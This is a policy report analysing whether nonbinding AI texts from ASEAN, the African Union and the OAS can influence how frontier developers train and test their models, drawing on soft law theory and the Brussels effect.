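# Whether nonbinding regional agreements among middle powers can shape frontier AI development

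## What soft law, consensus and middle power mean here

Regional organisations including the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the African Union and the Organization of American States (OAS) have published texts on how companies and governments should build and use artificial intelligence (AI). The texts have no legal force, and most of the governments behind them have no domestic company that builds the most capable systems. Whether such a text can still change how a company abroad builds its models depends partly on the facts and partly on what counts as a nonbinding text, a middle power and a change.

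### Who trains frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The United States and China dominate the field. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford HAI, counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. Companies working alone produced 87 of the year's 95 notable models, led by OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11).

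That count of "notable" models extends beyond the frontier, because it also includes models chosen for historical significance or heavy citation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that every model at the frontier of capability between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States, while Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. If the Indonesian or Nigerian government wants a say in training, it therefore has to influence a company in California or Hangzhou that operates under another government's law.

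### Soft law and hard law

Soft law here means written commitments or guidance that governments or companies adopt without a legal obligation to follow them. Hard law means legally binding rules that a regulator, a court or an agreed dispute procedure can enforce. Many lawyers also distinguish the two by legal obligation. But this distinction leaves out two other differences between texts that matter to a company deciding how seriously to take one.

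*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) separates three features of international rules. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds states or other actors. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is how much authority the parties have given a third party, such as a court, to interpret and apply the rules and settle disputes. Each can vary independently of the others.

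Their examples come from older diplomacy. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer is a binding treaty, but most of its commitments are so general that a state could hardly breach them, and no independent authority backed them. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, had moderately precise terms, but its signatories made plain that it was not legally binding. An example of delegation is the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe's High Commissioner on National Minorities, who has a real mandate to prevent conflict but works under norms that are neither binding nor exact.

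Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, adopt this scheme and call a text soft if it is weak on any of the three features, which would make even the ozone convention partly soft. The regional AI texts are nonbinding, so they are soft on either view. They differ from one another in precision and delegation.

Precision matters more where no court interprets the rules. Abbott and colleagues observe that the actors a vague international norm is meant to govern usually end up interpreting it themselves. A developer asked to make its models "safe" can conclude that they already are, but it has less room for interpretation if asked to test for a named hazard before release and publish the result. A precise rule is not always stricter, though. Drivers who normally go 50 miles an hour may slow down more for a sign that reads "drive slowly" than for a 55-mile-an-hour limit.

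All three features describe the text rather than its effects. Abbott and colleagues leave effects out deliberately, because a definition that included compliance would make it impossible to ask whether harder law produces more of it. They also think nonbinding declarations can, over time, shape what states and other actors expect of one another. We therefore can't tell from the label "soft" whether a text has influence.

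Treaties ordinarily bind states, so if ASEAN's members signed a binding AI treaty, a developer in San Francisco would have no obligations under it until a member passed a national law, and then only as far as that law could reach. A regional body that replaced a soft text with a binding one would still have most of its work to do. Governments also have reasons to prefer soft texts. Shaffer and Pollack list easier negotiation, a smaller loss of sovereignty and more freedom to adjust when the facts are uncertain, as they usually are in AI.

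### Consensus

Consensus is a decision rule under which a group adopts a text only if no member objects. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* describes it as adoption without a vote and distinguishes it from unanimity, since a member can let a text through despite reservations about parts of it. South Centre's *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026) gives the World Trade Organization's more exact wording, under which a body has decided by consensus if no member present at the meeting formally objects.

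Consensus requires that no member objects, whereas unanimity, in the strict sense, requires every member to say yes. If nine of eleven members like a draft, one dislikes it but keeps quiet, and one has no view, the draft passes under consensus but fails under unanimity. If the member who dislikes it speaks up, it fails under consensus too, though it would still pass easily by majority vote. ASEAN has eleven members, now including Timor-Leste (ASEAN 2026). Article 20 of the ASEAN Charter makes consultation and consensus the basic rule of decision, according to Fulcrum's *The Myanmar Crisis and the Challenge of Maintaining ASEAN Consensus*.

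Diplomats have disagreed about whether a single objection is enough to block consensus. Dipublico's *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* recounts the end of the 2013 conference on the Arms Trade Treaty, where Syria, Iran and North Korea objected to the final text. Mexico argued that overwhelming majority support was enough for consensus, and Nigeria, Japan and others agreed. Russia protested, and the president of the conference ruled that there was no consensus. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty a few days later by 154 votes to 3. At the 2010 climate conference in Cancún, by contrast, the Mexican chair overruled Bolivia's express objection and declared consensus. Much depends on the chair, but we assume here that one objection is enough, because the stricter reading is safer.

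### Middle power

"Middle power" has no settled meaning, and some definitions nearly decide in advance whether such countries can shape frontier AI development. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) uses the term for nations that have significant institutional and industrial capacity but cannot develop frontier AI, and adds that they do not control whether and how AI gets built. Even if that lack of control were part of the definition, middle powers could still influence development.

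In this report, a middle power is a state other than the United States and China with enough economic, technical or diplomatic weight to affect others, especially when it acts with partners. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) instead identifies middle powers by their ambitions, as countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence how companies and governments develop, deploy and govern it. The paper recommends four strategies for these countries, including sharing sovereignty with others to amplify their influence.

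Singapore is tiny, but it qualifies because of its technical weight. Stanford HAI ranks it with Switzerland at the top of the world for AI researchers and developers per head. Nigeria is harder to classify. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Artificial intelligence beyond the superpowers* (2018) described middle powers as generally prosperous and technologically advanced, with small or medium-sized populations, and named Singapore as one. Nigeria, with more than 200 million people and a low average income, fits almost none of that description. But AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* speaks of "advanced economies" and still includes India, whose claim rests heavily on size and diplomatic standing. Nigeria has a similar but weaker claim, based on its market and its place in the African Union. It seems right to count it, though most of its weight in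 AI would come from acting with others.

Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, counts the European Union (EU) among the "so-called middle powers", next to the United Kingdom and South Korea, although it is not a state. Its position in AI fits that description, since Epoch AI credits it with 45 large-scale models, three more than the United Kingdom and far fewer than either leader. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that the EU's long-term budget requires unanimity and that member governments still compete over where to put computing capacity. But the EU can pass laws that bind companies directly across its territory, such as the AI Act, and ASEAN and the African Union have no equivalent power. The EU's members are middle powers, but the bloc itself is best treated as a comparison case for what binding rules can do.

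The OAS is the most awkward case because the United States belongs to it. Brazil, Canada and Mexico all qualify as middle powers, but an OAS text is not an agreement among middle powers alone. If an American developer changed its conduct after such a text appeared, it might well be responding to the wishes of its own government instead.

### Development and deployment

Development covers a company's choices in training, testing and securing a model before anyone uses it. Deployment means offering the finished model to users in a given place and on given terms.

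Suppose a government wants chatbots to stop explaining how to make a certain poison. The cheap response is a local refusal, in which a company adds a filter that makes its chatbot decline the question only for accounts in that country. The model itself, meaning the billions of numerical values that training produced, doesn't change, and users in other countries still get the old answer. The company could remove the filter in an afternoon. At greater expense, the company could act before release by taking the relevant chemistry out of the training data, or by testing the model for this hazard and holding it back until it passes. Users everywhere would then get a different model, or the same model later.

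A measure can have a worldwide effect without changing how a model is developed. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic, an American frontier developer, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Brookings, the company could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all users until the government lifted the controls. This affected who could use two finished models, not how Anthropic had trained them. A company might also retrain a separate version of a model for one country. Although that involves more training, this report counts the change as local if the main model stays the same.

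### The argument and how to test it

The case for regional influence comes down to three premises:

1. The regional texts contain requests that apply to developers of frontier models.
2. Those developers have a reason to comply, although no law obliges them to.
3. When they comply, they change how they develop models, and not only how they offer them in the region.

If all of these premises hold for the same request, nonbinding regional texts can shape frontier AI development. But a text might contain one request about testing before release, which developers ignore, and another about labelling AI-generated images for local users, which they follow willingly. Each premise would then be true of at least one request, but the conclusion would not follow.

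A soft text looks weakest on the second premise. Shaffer and Pollack remark that legal instruments are not agents, and that states and other actors use them for their purposes. Someone, such as a ministry with a contract to award or the company's own staff, therefore has to give the developer a reason to act on the text. The conclusion is only about what can happen, so one well-documented case would establish it. A lack of cases would count against it without refuting it.

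Shaffer and Pollack quote a distinction by the legal scholar Kal Raustiala between compliance, where behaviour conforms to a rule, and effectiveness, where the rule led to the behaviour. A company that already tests its models complies with a text calling for testing as soon as it appears, but the text did not cause the testing. To credit a text with influence on development, one has to show that the developer's conduct changed, that it would not have changed without the text, and that the change reached development and not only local deployment.

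In a hypothetical case, a regional body in Southeast Asia publishes a guide asking developers to check before release whether a model gives dangerous chemical instructions when asked in Indonesian, Thai or Khmer. Ten months later, an American developer releases a new model with a safety report that covers all three languages. The report on its previous model covered only English and Spanish. Tests had shown that the new model was far more likely to give such instructions in Khmer, and the company retrained it before release.

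The company's conduct clearly changed, and the change reached development because the company retrained the model itself, which users in Norway also get. But the guide may not have caused all of this. Suppose an internal plan, written four months before the guide came out, already scheduled tests in Indonesian and Thai because a large bank in Jakarta had asked for them. Then the guide didn't cause those two tests. Khmer was not in the plan, and the company has hardly any customers in Cambodia. If its staff added Khmer because the guide listed it, the guide influenced that test and the retraining that followed.

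An outsider would rarely see the internal plan and would have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether rival developers added Khmer at the same time for some other reason. The guide's influence might also be less direct. If Indonesia copied the guide into its government purchasing rules and the company ran the tests to win a contract, the guide would still count as a cause, provided that Indonesia would not have written the rule without it. Turning soft law into a statute, treaty, contract or procurement rule is called hardening. If the company had instead run the Khmer test after release and responded with a filter for accounts in Cambodia, the guide might well have caused the change, but only in deployment.

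## What the ASEAN, African Union and OAS texts ask of AI developers

The first premise of the case for regional influence is that the regional texts contain requests that apply to developers of frontier models. One way to check this is to take each sentence that sounds like a request and ask whether a company such as OpenAI or Alibaba could breach it, meaning that someone could show that the company's conduct doesn't match the sentence. If nobody could show that, it contains no request that applies to the company.

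### ASEAN's guides

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the bloc's main text, the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, in February 2024. It is written for "organisations in the region" that design, develop and deploy "traditional AI technologies", mostly for commercial use. Both phrases limit how far the guide applies to frontier developers. A company that trains its models in California may not count as an organisation in the region, although its Singapore office might. The guide's list of definitions does not include "traditional AI", but the guide leaves generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, for a later adaptation. Its examples are systems that screen job applications, score borrowers or steer cars.

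The ASEAN guide defines a developer as an entity that designs, codes or produces an AI system, and a deployer as one that uses or implements it. A Thai bank that buys a chatbot from an American company is a deployer. Most of the guide's duties fall on deployers, which should tell people when they use AI, test their systems regularly for bias, assess risks before launch and answer for the decisions the systems make. A deployer that buys a system from someone else should work with the developer to achieve transparency.

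Some of the guide's passages do concern how a system is built. It recommends that training data be diverse and representative, and that organisations assess risks before they start collecting data or modelling. They should also guard against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted examples in the training data. Both developers and deployers should build in privacy from the start and avoid designs that trick users. The guide also suggests model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for and how its makers evaluated it.

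Some of the guide is specific enough that a developer could clearly breach it. For example, a company that trained a hiring system only on men's applications would fall short of the passage on representative data. But most of the wording is looser. The principle on security and safety begins, "AI systems should be safe and sufficiently secure against malicious attacks", and a developer can decide for itself what is sufficient. The guide doesn't specify any hazard that a general-purpose model must be tested for, any score that should stop a release or any result that a company should publish.

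Adoption of the ASEAN guide is voluntary, and the guide does not replace any national law. It also acknowledges that a central ethics board may be too much for a small company, which can instead concentrate on the risks such a board would manage. ASEAN bodies are supposed to review the guide periodically, in consultation with industry, and the guide recommends a working group of member states to oversee AI governance initiatives. These provisions allow for some follow-up, but they do not assign anyone to check a company's conduct against the guide.

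The most exact procedure appears in the ASEAN guide, but only as an example of good internal governance. Singapore's government lets its own product teams experiment freely with custom products based on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. But a team needs approval from a central AI workgroup before it tests a product on users outside the team, and again before it releases the product to everyone. An outsider with access to the records could easily tell whether a team had skipped a step. ASEAN would be making a serious request if it asked frontier developers to get similar approvals from an outside body.

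ASEAN's expanded 2025 guide on generative AI removed the 2024 guide's restriction to traditional systems. The 2024 guide had already listed the risks to cover, including false answers, deepfakes, leaks of private information and infringement of intellectual property. It had also recommended a framework for shared responsibility. This is probably the most relevant item for a model's developer, because such a framework has to divide duties between the company that trained the model and the businesses that build on it.

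The expansion groups its recommendations under nine headings, including testing and assurance, incident reporting, and research on safety and alignment (work on making models pursue the goals their designers intend). These policy recommendations are the closest ASEAN comes to addressing frontier development, but a government would have to make them more specific before a developer could fail to meet them.

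A third text, the *ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap (2025–2030)*, covers ASEAN governments' policy work up to 2030. ASEAN's digital economy pact, reported in November in CNA's *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact* (2026), is a different kind of agreement because it is binding.

### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

ASEAN member states adopted the declaration establishing the ASEAN AI Safety Network on 26 October 2025, at their summit in Kuala Lumpur (ASEAN, 2025). CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* describes the network as a voluntary and nonbinding mechanism for sharing knowledge, coordinating research and supporting safeguards for the deployment of AI. Despite the similar name, this mandate is more modest than that of the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body whose staff test frontier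 models. Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* files the declaration under "design and testing standards", which suggests a closer connection to AI development than the functions in CADE's summary do.

Malaysia proposed the network and has done most of the work to set it up. The digital ministers endorsed the project in January 2025, and a feasibility study followed, according to *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025), a release from MyDIGITAL, the government agency that led the consultation. The network is meant to support two existing groups, the senior digital officials and the Working Group on AI Governance, by building skills, promoting safety research and helping organisations adopt AI safely. The two guides and the roadmap will steer its work, so it starts with the requests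 those texts already contain and would need a new decision to make stronger ones.

In December 2025 the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) still described the launch as upcoming. The following month the digital ministers endorsed the declaration and Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, confirmed that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, as The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reported. The ministers also adopted a declaration in Hanoi that promised more joint work on safety. According to The Star's *Asean Digital Ministers' Meeting adopts Hanoi Declaration on digital cooperation* (2026), the working group guides this work and the network supports it. CADE adds that the leaders had left ministers to settle the operating rules and funding. These steps establish an institution, but they don't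 show whether its staff will ever test a model or ask a developer for anything.

ASEAN's leaders gave more attention in 2026 to getting businesses to use AI. In its May summit statement, ASEAN welcomed an initiative on "AI-Powered MSME Growth" (MSMEs are micro, small and medium enterprises). The Nation, a Thai newspaper, reported a separate leaders' declaration on the same subject. This is a sensible priority because such firms make up about 95% of the region's enterprises, but it has little to do with how a frontier developer trains a model.

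At the November summit in Manila, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a digital package with ASEAN that would include developing AI safety standards, according to The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026). He said little about how the two sides would fund the package or carry it out, and it is unclear whether the network will be involved.

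By contrast, Australia's government has promised a bill in early 2027 that would require companies to let independent evaluators examine their models and to keep security controls in place at every stage of development. A frontier developer could breach either requirement, for instance by refusing an evaluator access. These rules would be binding in Australia, but ASEAN could put the same requirements in a voluntary guide. They would still be fairly precise, and an outsider could say which developers had followed them.

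### The African Union's strategy and communiqué

The main African text is the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy: Harnessing AI for Africa's Development and Prosperity* (2024), which the Union's Executive Council adopted at a session in Accra on 18 and 19 July 2024. Most of its fifteen action areas aim to promote development through skills, computing power, investment, support for start-ups, and the use of AI in farming, schools and hospitals. One action area provides for technical standards on the safety and security of AI systems across the continent.

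The strategy's summary ends with calls to particular groups. The African Union Commission, the organisation's executive arm, should write a five-year implementation plan, hold a yearly conference on AI safety and security, and study the short-, medium- and long-term risks to Africa. Member states should develop national strategies, keep AI talent from leaving, and create regulatory instruments for the safety and security of "advanced and complex AI Systems", a phrase that would cover frontier models. The private sector should invest in AI solutions, work with innovators, and help Africa build its datasets, computing capacity and skills. Development partners, meaning foreign donors and similar bodies, should support the same effort.

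The African Union strategy calls for private-sector investment in Africa. If that includes OpenAI, the company would fall short by investing nothing there. An outsider could check whether a company had invested, but the company could fully comply without changing how it trains or tests its models.

Elsewhere, the strategy attributes bias in AI partly to data that mostly come from developed countries and to development teams that lack diversity. It calls for regulations on "how to design, train and operate AI systems" in a way that respects African rights, cultures and values. Such regulations could affect AI development if governments wrote them. For data, however, the strategy concentrates on making high-quality datasets available within Africa. Its practical response to the faults in foreign companies' models is therefore largely to help Africans build their own. This may well be a better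 use of African governments' effort, since they have little say in how Californian companies train their models.

The African Union planned to carry out the strategy in two phases between 2025 and 2030. The first covers national strategies, governance bodies and fundraising, and the second covers the main projects. Both phases therefore depend on what governments and the Commission do.

The African Union Peace and Security Council, which handles conflict on the continent, adopted a later text on 16 April. Its *Communiqué* (2026) cites Article 7 of the council's founding protocol, under which member states agree to accept and implement the council's decisions, so "nonbinding" may be too simple a label as far as states are concerned. Companies are not parties to the protocol, and the council addresses its strongest language to the Commission, which it "requests" and "directs" to finish a study,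 set up a fund for AI and explore a centre of excellence. On matters that might affect a developer, it mostly "emphasizes", "underscores" or "advocates", though it uses "calls for" once.

In one paragraph, the council underscores the importance of promoting industrial policies that favour keeping data in Africa, technology transfer and "disclosure of source code". No frontier developer would welcome a duty to hand over its source code, and a company that refused would plainly be in breach. But a government would first have to adopt such a policy and decide whose code it covered. Even then, African engineers might learn a lot about how a company built a model, but disclosure might not change how the company builds the next one.

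The other paragraph calls for the development of AI systems in African languages. Adding a language properly usually means changing the training data, so a frontier developer that took up this call would be changing development in the sense this report uses. But the council does not address the call to anyone in particular. A start-up in Nairobi could answer it as well as Google could, and Google would not breach it by leaving the work to the start-up.

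Under the communiqué, the Commission and an advisory group are also to monitor developments in AI and send the council periodic reports on risks, opportunities and governance, with recommendations on regulation. These reports could be used to name companies whose models create problems in Africa, but the communiqué doesn't require companies to supply information for them.

Dersso and Habu (2026), in *From Optimism to AI Realism*, read the communiqué as a turn towards realism after an enthusiastic first meeting on AI in June 2024. Writing for Amani Africa, a research organisation in Addis Ababa, they worry that separate initiatives across the African Union will fragment its policy, and want one coherent framework for the whole Union. They also list issues the council should look at more closely, including autonomous weapons, data centres' use of water and electricity, job losses and biometric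 surveillance, but the list does not include testing frontier models before release.

### The OAS framework and declaration

OAS member states began work on a common framework in 2023. The OECD's *Inter-American Framework and Guidelines on Data Governance and Artificial Intelligence (MIGDIA)* (2026) describes a roadmap with thematic guidelines, a regional study and a model policy that governments can adapt. The roadmap was a response to the difficulties governments in the region have had adopting models from elsewhere.

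Government representatives wrote the guidelines with contributions from civil society and companies, and OAS's *Open regional public consultation* (2024) then invited comments from the public. A General Assembly resolution on strengthening democracy had assigned the task to the OAS Department for Effective Public Management. That department works on how governments run themselves, which fits the framework's main focus on how governments should manage data and AI.

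In comments under the guidelines' research and development theme, Derechos Digitales, a digital rights organisation in Latin America, recommended laws that protect and promote research based on data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of data. The proposal is addressed to legislators, and it would make some uses of data easier rather than restrict what data a developer may train on.

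The OAS ministerial declaration *Towards the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Deployment of AI* (2024) has the title that comes closest to frontier development. Science and technology ministers from the Americas adopted it in Washington on 13 December 2024. In its press release, OAS (2024) called the declaration "groundbreaking" and announced an AI governance initiative alongside it.

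The declaration has twenty operative paragraphs, and it is possible to sort all of them by addressee:

- Eight urge, recommend or encourage member states to do something, such as sharing good practices or developing model governance frameworks.
- Four ask the OAS secretariat for integral development to arrange dialogues, training and coordination.
- Four record what the ministers themselves will do, including setting up two working groups and defining an "Inter-American AI agenda".
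- One encourages the OAS's research centres to do work that informs policy.
- Three thank or acknowledge governments and research centres.

None of the twenty addresses an AI company. Companies appear as participants in dialogues, partners in research and trainers of policymakers.

The first paragraph of the OAS declaration urges member states "to engage in an effort" to make AI in the region safe and trustworthy, both when companies build it and when they offer it to users. Because the United States is a member, the OAS is on paper the only one of the three organisations with a member government that could directly regulate most frontier AI development. But a government could satisfy this wording by holding a seminar, so it would be very hard to show that a state had breached it, let alone a company.

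The declaration leaves follow-up to the two working groups, one on governance and regulatory models and the other on regional cooperation. It encourages member states to fund the work as their resources allow and sets no reporting deadline.

### What the three have in common

| | ASEAN | African Union | OAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main texts | Guide (2024), generative AI expansion (2025), AI Safety Network declaration (2025) | Continental strategy (2024), Peace and Security Council communiqué (2026) | Data and AI framework (from 2023), ministerial declaration (2024) |
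| Who acted | Digital ministers for the guide; national leaders for the network | Executive Council; Peace and Security Council | Member states; science and technology ministers |
| Main addressees | Organisations in the region, especially deployers; governments | The Commission, member states, private sector, donors | Member states and the OAS secretariat |
| Typical verbs | "should", "are encouraged to" | "calls upon", "underscores", "requests" | "urge", "recommend", "encourage" |
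| Follow-up | Periodic review of the guide; a working group | Periodic reports from the Commission to the council | Two working groups |
| Nearest approach to frontier training or testing | Representative training data; policy recommendations on testing and alignment research | Future regulations on training; source code disclosure; African languages | Model frameworks that states may adapt |
| Could a frontier developer breach it? | In a few general passages | By declining to invest, but not through its training or testing | No |

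The ASEAN texts best support the first premise. After ASEAN expanded its guidance to cover generative AI, its general advice on data, security and testing could reasonably apply to a frontier developer. A company that released a powerful model without testing it would be acting against that advice, and an outsider could point this out.

The large frontier developers already test their models before release and publish reports on the results. They were testing before ASEAN asked developers to do so, which in Raustiala's terms is compliance without effectiveness. A request can change conduct only if some developer isn't already meeting it.

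A regional body could easily change this by asking developers to test a model's safeguards in Swahili or Quechua before release and publish the results, much like the hypothetical request about Khmer. It would be clear whether a company had complied. Such a request would suit all three organisations, which share an interest in local languages and cultures, but none of their main texts includes one this precise for frontier developers. The first premise therefore holds only in a weak form, because the requests that apply to frontier developers are general and the specific ones are addressed to others.

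### Influence in the other direction

Technology companies had a chance to influence the ASEAN and OAS texts before they were final. Reuters reported in October 2023 that ASEAN had sent a draft of its guide to companies including Meta, IBM and Google for comment. The OAS hosted two dialogues on AI in 2023 that brought together officials and senior executives from major technology companies. The ministers cite those dialogues in the preamble to their 2024 declaration.

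Consultation like this is normal, and nearly unavoidable for a voluntary text, since officials need to know whether anyone will follow it. It isn't evidence that the companies weakened the guide. To show that, one would have to compare the draft with the final version and trace a deletion to a company's comment. Still, a government that wants a developer to do something burdensome should expect the developer to argue against it during drafting, and at least three large developers had the opportunity to do so with ASEAN's guide.

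The African Union's relationship with Google is closer. On 17 February 2026, the African Union Commission and Google signed a memorandum of understanding on how they intend to cooperate. The African Union (2026) lists five priorities. Four concern infrastructure, skills, research and start-ups, and the fifth is "Policy, governance, and responsible AI frameworks". Google also announced AI training for African public officials, a plan to train 3 million students and teachers by 2030, and free access to two of its AI products, Gemini Pro and NotebookLM.

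Google, a frontier developer, is now helping to train officials who may later have to regulate it, and its agreement with the Commission also covers governance frameworks. Google doesn't need to lobby very hard if the training passes on its view of what is reasonable, as it may. This is a risk rather than a finding, and the announcement doesn't give Google a veto or a role in writing any particular rule.

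The other reading is more favourable to the strategy, which had called on the private sector to help build skills, datasets and computing capacity. Nineteen months later, a frontier developer promised help with skills and infrastructure in an agreement that names the strategy as a guide. This is the clearest sign that a frontier developer has paid attention to any of the regional texts.

Most of what Google promised, however, fails the three tests of influence. Free accounts and courses are deployment, and they bring Google users and goodwill in a young and growing market, so the company may well have offered them even without the African Union's strategy. Support for Amharic could be an exception. According to the African Union, the tools now support local languages including Amharic, which is widely spoken in Ethiopia, and language support often depends on choices made in training. If Google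 added or improved Amharic because of the strategy, that would be a small example of regional influence on development. Nothing in the announcement indicates this, and a global company has its own reasons to add languages. The Peace and Security Council's call for AI in African languages can't be the cause either, because it came two months after the signing.

Some leaders in these regions are uneasy about how much influence technology companies have. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said at the time of the Manila summit that global technology corporations must not be allowed to dictate how AI develops and who governs it, according to The Star's *Stronger AI safeguards needed* (2026). That is much stronger than anything in ASEAN's guide, which directs ASEAN officials to consult industry when they revise it.

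### Whether silence on frontier training is a failure

The texts do not cover training runs in California or Hangzhou, but this is not a failure when judged by their aims. They were meant to help governments make policy and help organisations use AI responsibly, and most organisations in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America use models that somebody else trained. ASEAN says its guide is meant to encourage alignment among its members and to make their frameworks work together. The African Union wants AI to serve development, and the OAS ministers wanted governments to learn from one another.

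The nonbinding form also suits the differences between ASEAN's members. The National Bureau of Asian Research (2025), an American research institute, says the voluntary approach lets each country govern AI according to its own circumstances and readiness, and leaves room for innovation. Singapore's government already runs approval gates for products based on language models. A member with few AI specialists could not staff such a system next year, but it could start with the guide's advice on disclosure.

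The same brief nevertheless urges ASEAN to begin considering more binding rules. Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) goes further and argues that a common regulation would give the members collective leverage. The dangers it discusses include misuse, AI-powered disinformation and cross-border data flows. These are mostly problems of how people use AI, so a binding ASEAN regulation designed around them could still fail to cover how frontier developers train their models.

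The defence seems right that the drafters can't be faulted for failing at a task they never set themselves. But accepting it means giving up the stronger claim that the current texts set out how frontier developers should build their models. An argument for regional influence then has to rely either on future texts with more exact requests, which ASEAN's description of its guide as a "living document" at least allows for, or on indirect influence through deployers.

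The indirect route is plausible because deployers can't do everything the guide recommends on their own. Suppose a hospital in Manila buys a chatbot for its patients. The hospital can tell them that they are talking to a machine, keep a nurse in charge and test the answers in Tagalog, but it has to go to the developer to find out whether the training data represented Filipino patients fairly or to have the model retrained. One hospital that asks about the data will probably just get a link to a model card. If hundreds of hospitals, banks and ministries across the region ask the same company similar questions because they are following the same guide, the company might start recording that information while it trains the next model.

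## Whether the Brussels effect can work without binding rules

The case for regional influence also depends on developers having a reason to comply with texts that do not bind them. Companies sometimes follow a government's rules outside its territory, and the best-known example is the spread of EU law. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) gave this phenomenon its name. If it depended only on market size, a voluntary guide from ASEAN or the African Union might have a similar effect.

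The Brussels effect takes two forms. In the de facto form, a company applies an EU rule everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making several. In the de jure form, other governments write a similar rule into their own law. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) explains that the de facto form often comes first, because exporters that have already paid to meet the EU rule lobby their own governments to adopt it, so that rivals who sell only at home have to pay as well. But the de facto effect can also occur alone. For example, an American company may follow European privacy rules worldwide even though American law hasn't changed.

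The Brussels effect doesn't require the EU to negotiate with other governments or threaten them. Bradford says companies respond to "involuntary incentives". They would prefer a laxer rule, but giving up their European customers would cost them more than obeying.

### Bradford's five conditions

1. The market must be large compared with the company's other sales. EU rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars had little effect on American manufacturers, who sold almost no cars in Europe. Japanese and Korean manufacturers sold many there, and they adapted.
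2. The jurisdiction needs regulatory capacity, which means the expertise to write workable rules and the authority to punish companies that break them.
3. It must want strict rules. A company that meets the strictest rule it faces can usually sell everywhere else too, so a lax rule has nothing to spread.
4. The targets of the rule must be unable to move away easily. European consumers stay in Europe when a safety rule raises the price of a toy, but a tax on financial transactions can send trading to another city.
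5. The product must be costly to split into versions, which Bradford calls non-divisibility.

If only the first four conditions hold, the company has to obey the rule inside Europe but not elsewhere. If the fifth also holds, the company follows the rule everywhere because splitting its operations by region is too difficult or expensive. *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021) gives several reasons why splitting can be hard. For example, two companies can't merge in some countries and stay separate in others, and some data systems are technically difficult to divide by region. Even when splitting is possible, a single production process may be cheaper.

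On regulatory capacity, Bradford argues in a 2014 article that a jurisdiction can force firms to adjust only if it can impose significant costs on those that don't comply by excluding them from its market. This nearly rules out a Brussels effect from a nonbinding text. But companies also care about their customers and reputations, which raises the question of how much of the effect depends on the penalty.

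### One standard or several

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) divides the company's choice into two decisions: whether to stay in the market and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or keep two versions. Selling one version is more profitable if the sales lost abroad, plus the extra cost of complying there, come to less than the cost of maintaining a second product. The initial cost of making a compliant product doesn't affect this comparison, because the company pays it either way.

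Much depends on how early in production a company has to split its product into regional versions. Tesla complied with a European rule on driver assistance by updating its software to limit Autopilot there, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A rule about training data would be much harder to confine to one region, since an AI company might have to train a second model. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking" and expect it to push companies towards a single global product.

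Suppose an American developer has worldwide sales of $20 billion and earns $400 million in profit in one region. The region passes a law requiring models to resist requests for dangerous chemical instructions in its languages. The figures are invented, and all amounts, including costs, are annual.

Retraining and testing the model costs $40 million. If the developer releases the retrained model everywhere, it loses another $20 million in other regions because the release is late and the model refuses some harmless questions. One global standard therefore costs $60 million. Keeping the old model in those regions avoids that loss, but maintaining two models costs $50 million, so a separate regional version costs $90 million in total.

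Leaving the region costs the developer its $400 million profit there. If it stays and ignores the law, it faces a one-in-six chance of a $600 million fine, an expected cost of $100 million. It also expects to lose $20 million in profit from banks and hospitals that insist on a compliant model, which brings the expected cost of ignoring the law to $120 million.

| Situation (costs in $ million a year) | One global standard | Separate regional version | Leave the region | Ignore the rule | Cheapest choice |
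|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding law that requires retraining | 60 | 90 | 400 | 120 | One global standard |
| Binding law that a local filter would satisfy | 25 | 5 | 400 | 120 | Separate version |
| Binding law that requires retraining, in a small market | 60 | 90 | 40 | 102 | Leave |
| Nonbinding guide that asks for retraining | 60 | 90 | 400 | 20 | Ignore |
| Nonbinding guide that asks only for tests | 3 | 53 | 400 | 20 | One global standard |

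When a law requires retraining, the developer does best to adopt one global standard, because maintaining a second model would cost more than the sales lost elsewhere. If a $5 million filter is enough to comply, the developer does better to switch it on only in the region that requires it and avoid the $20 million loss in the others. In the small market, the developer does best to leave, because it earns only $40 million there and would lose only $2 million from customers who want compliance.

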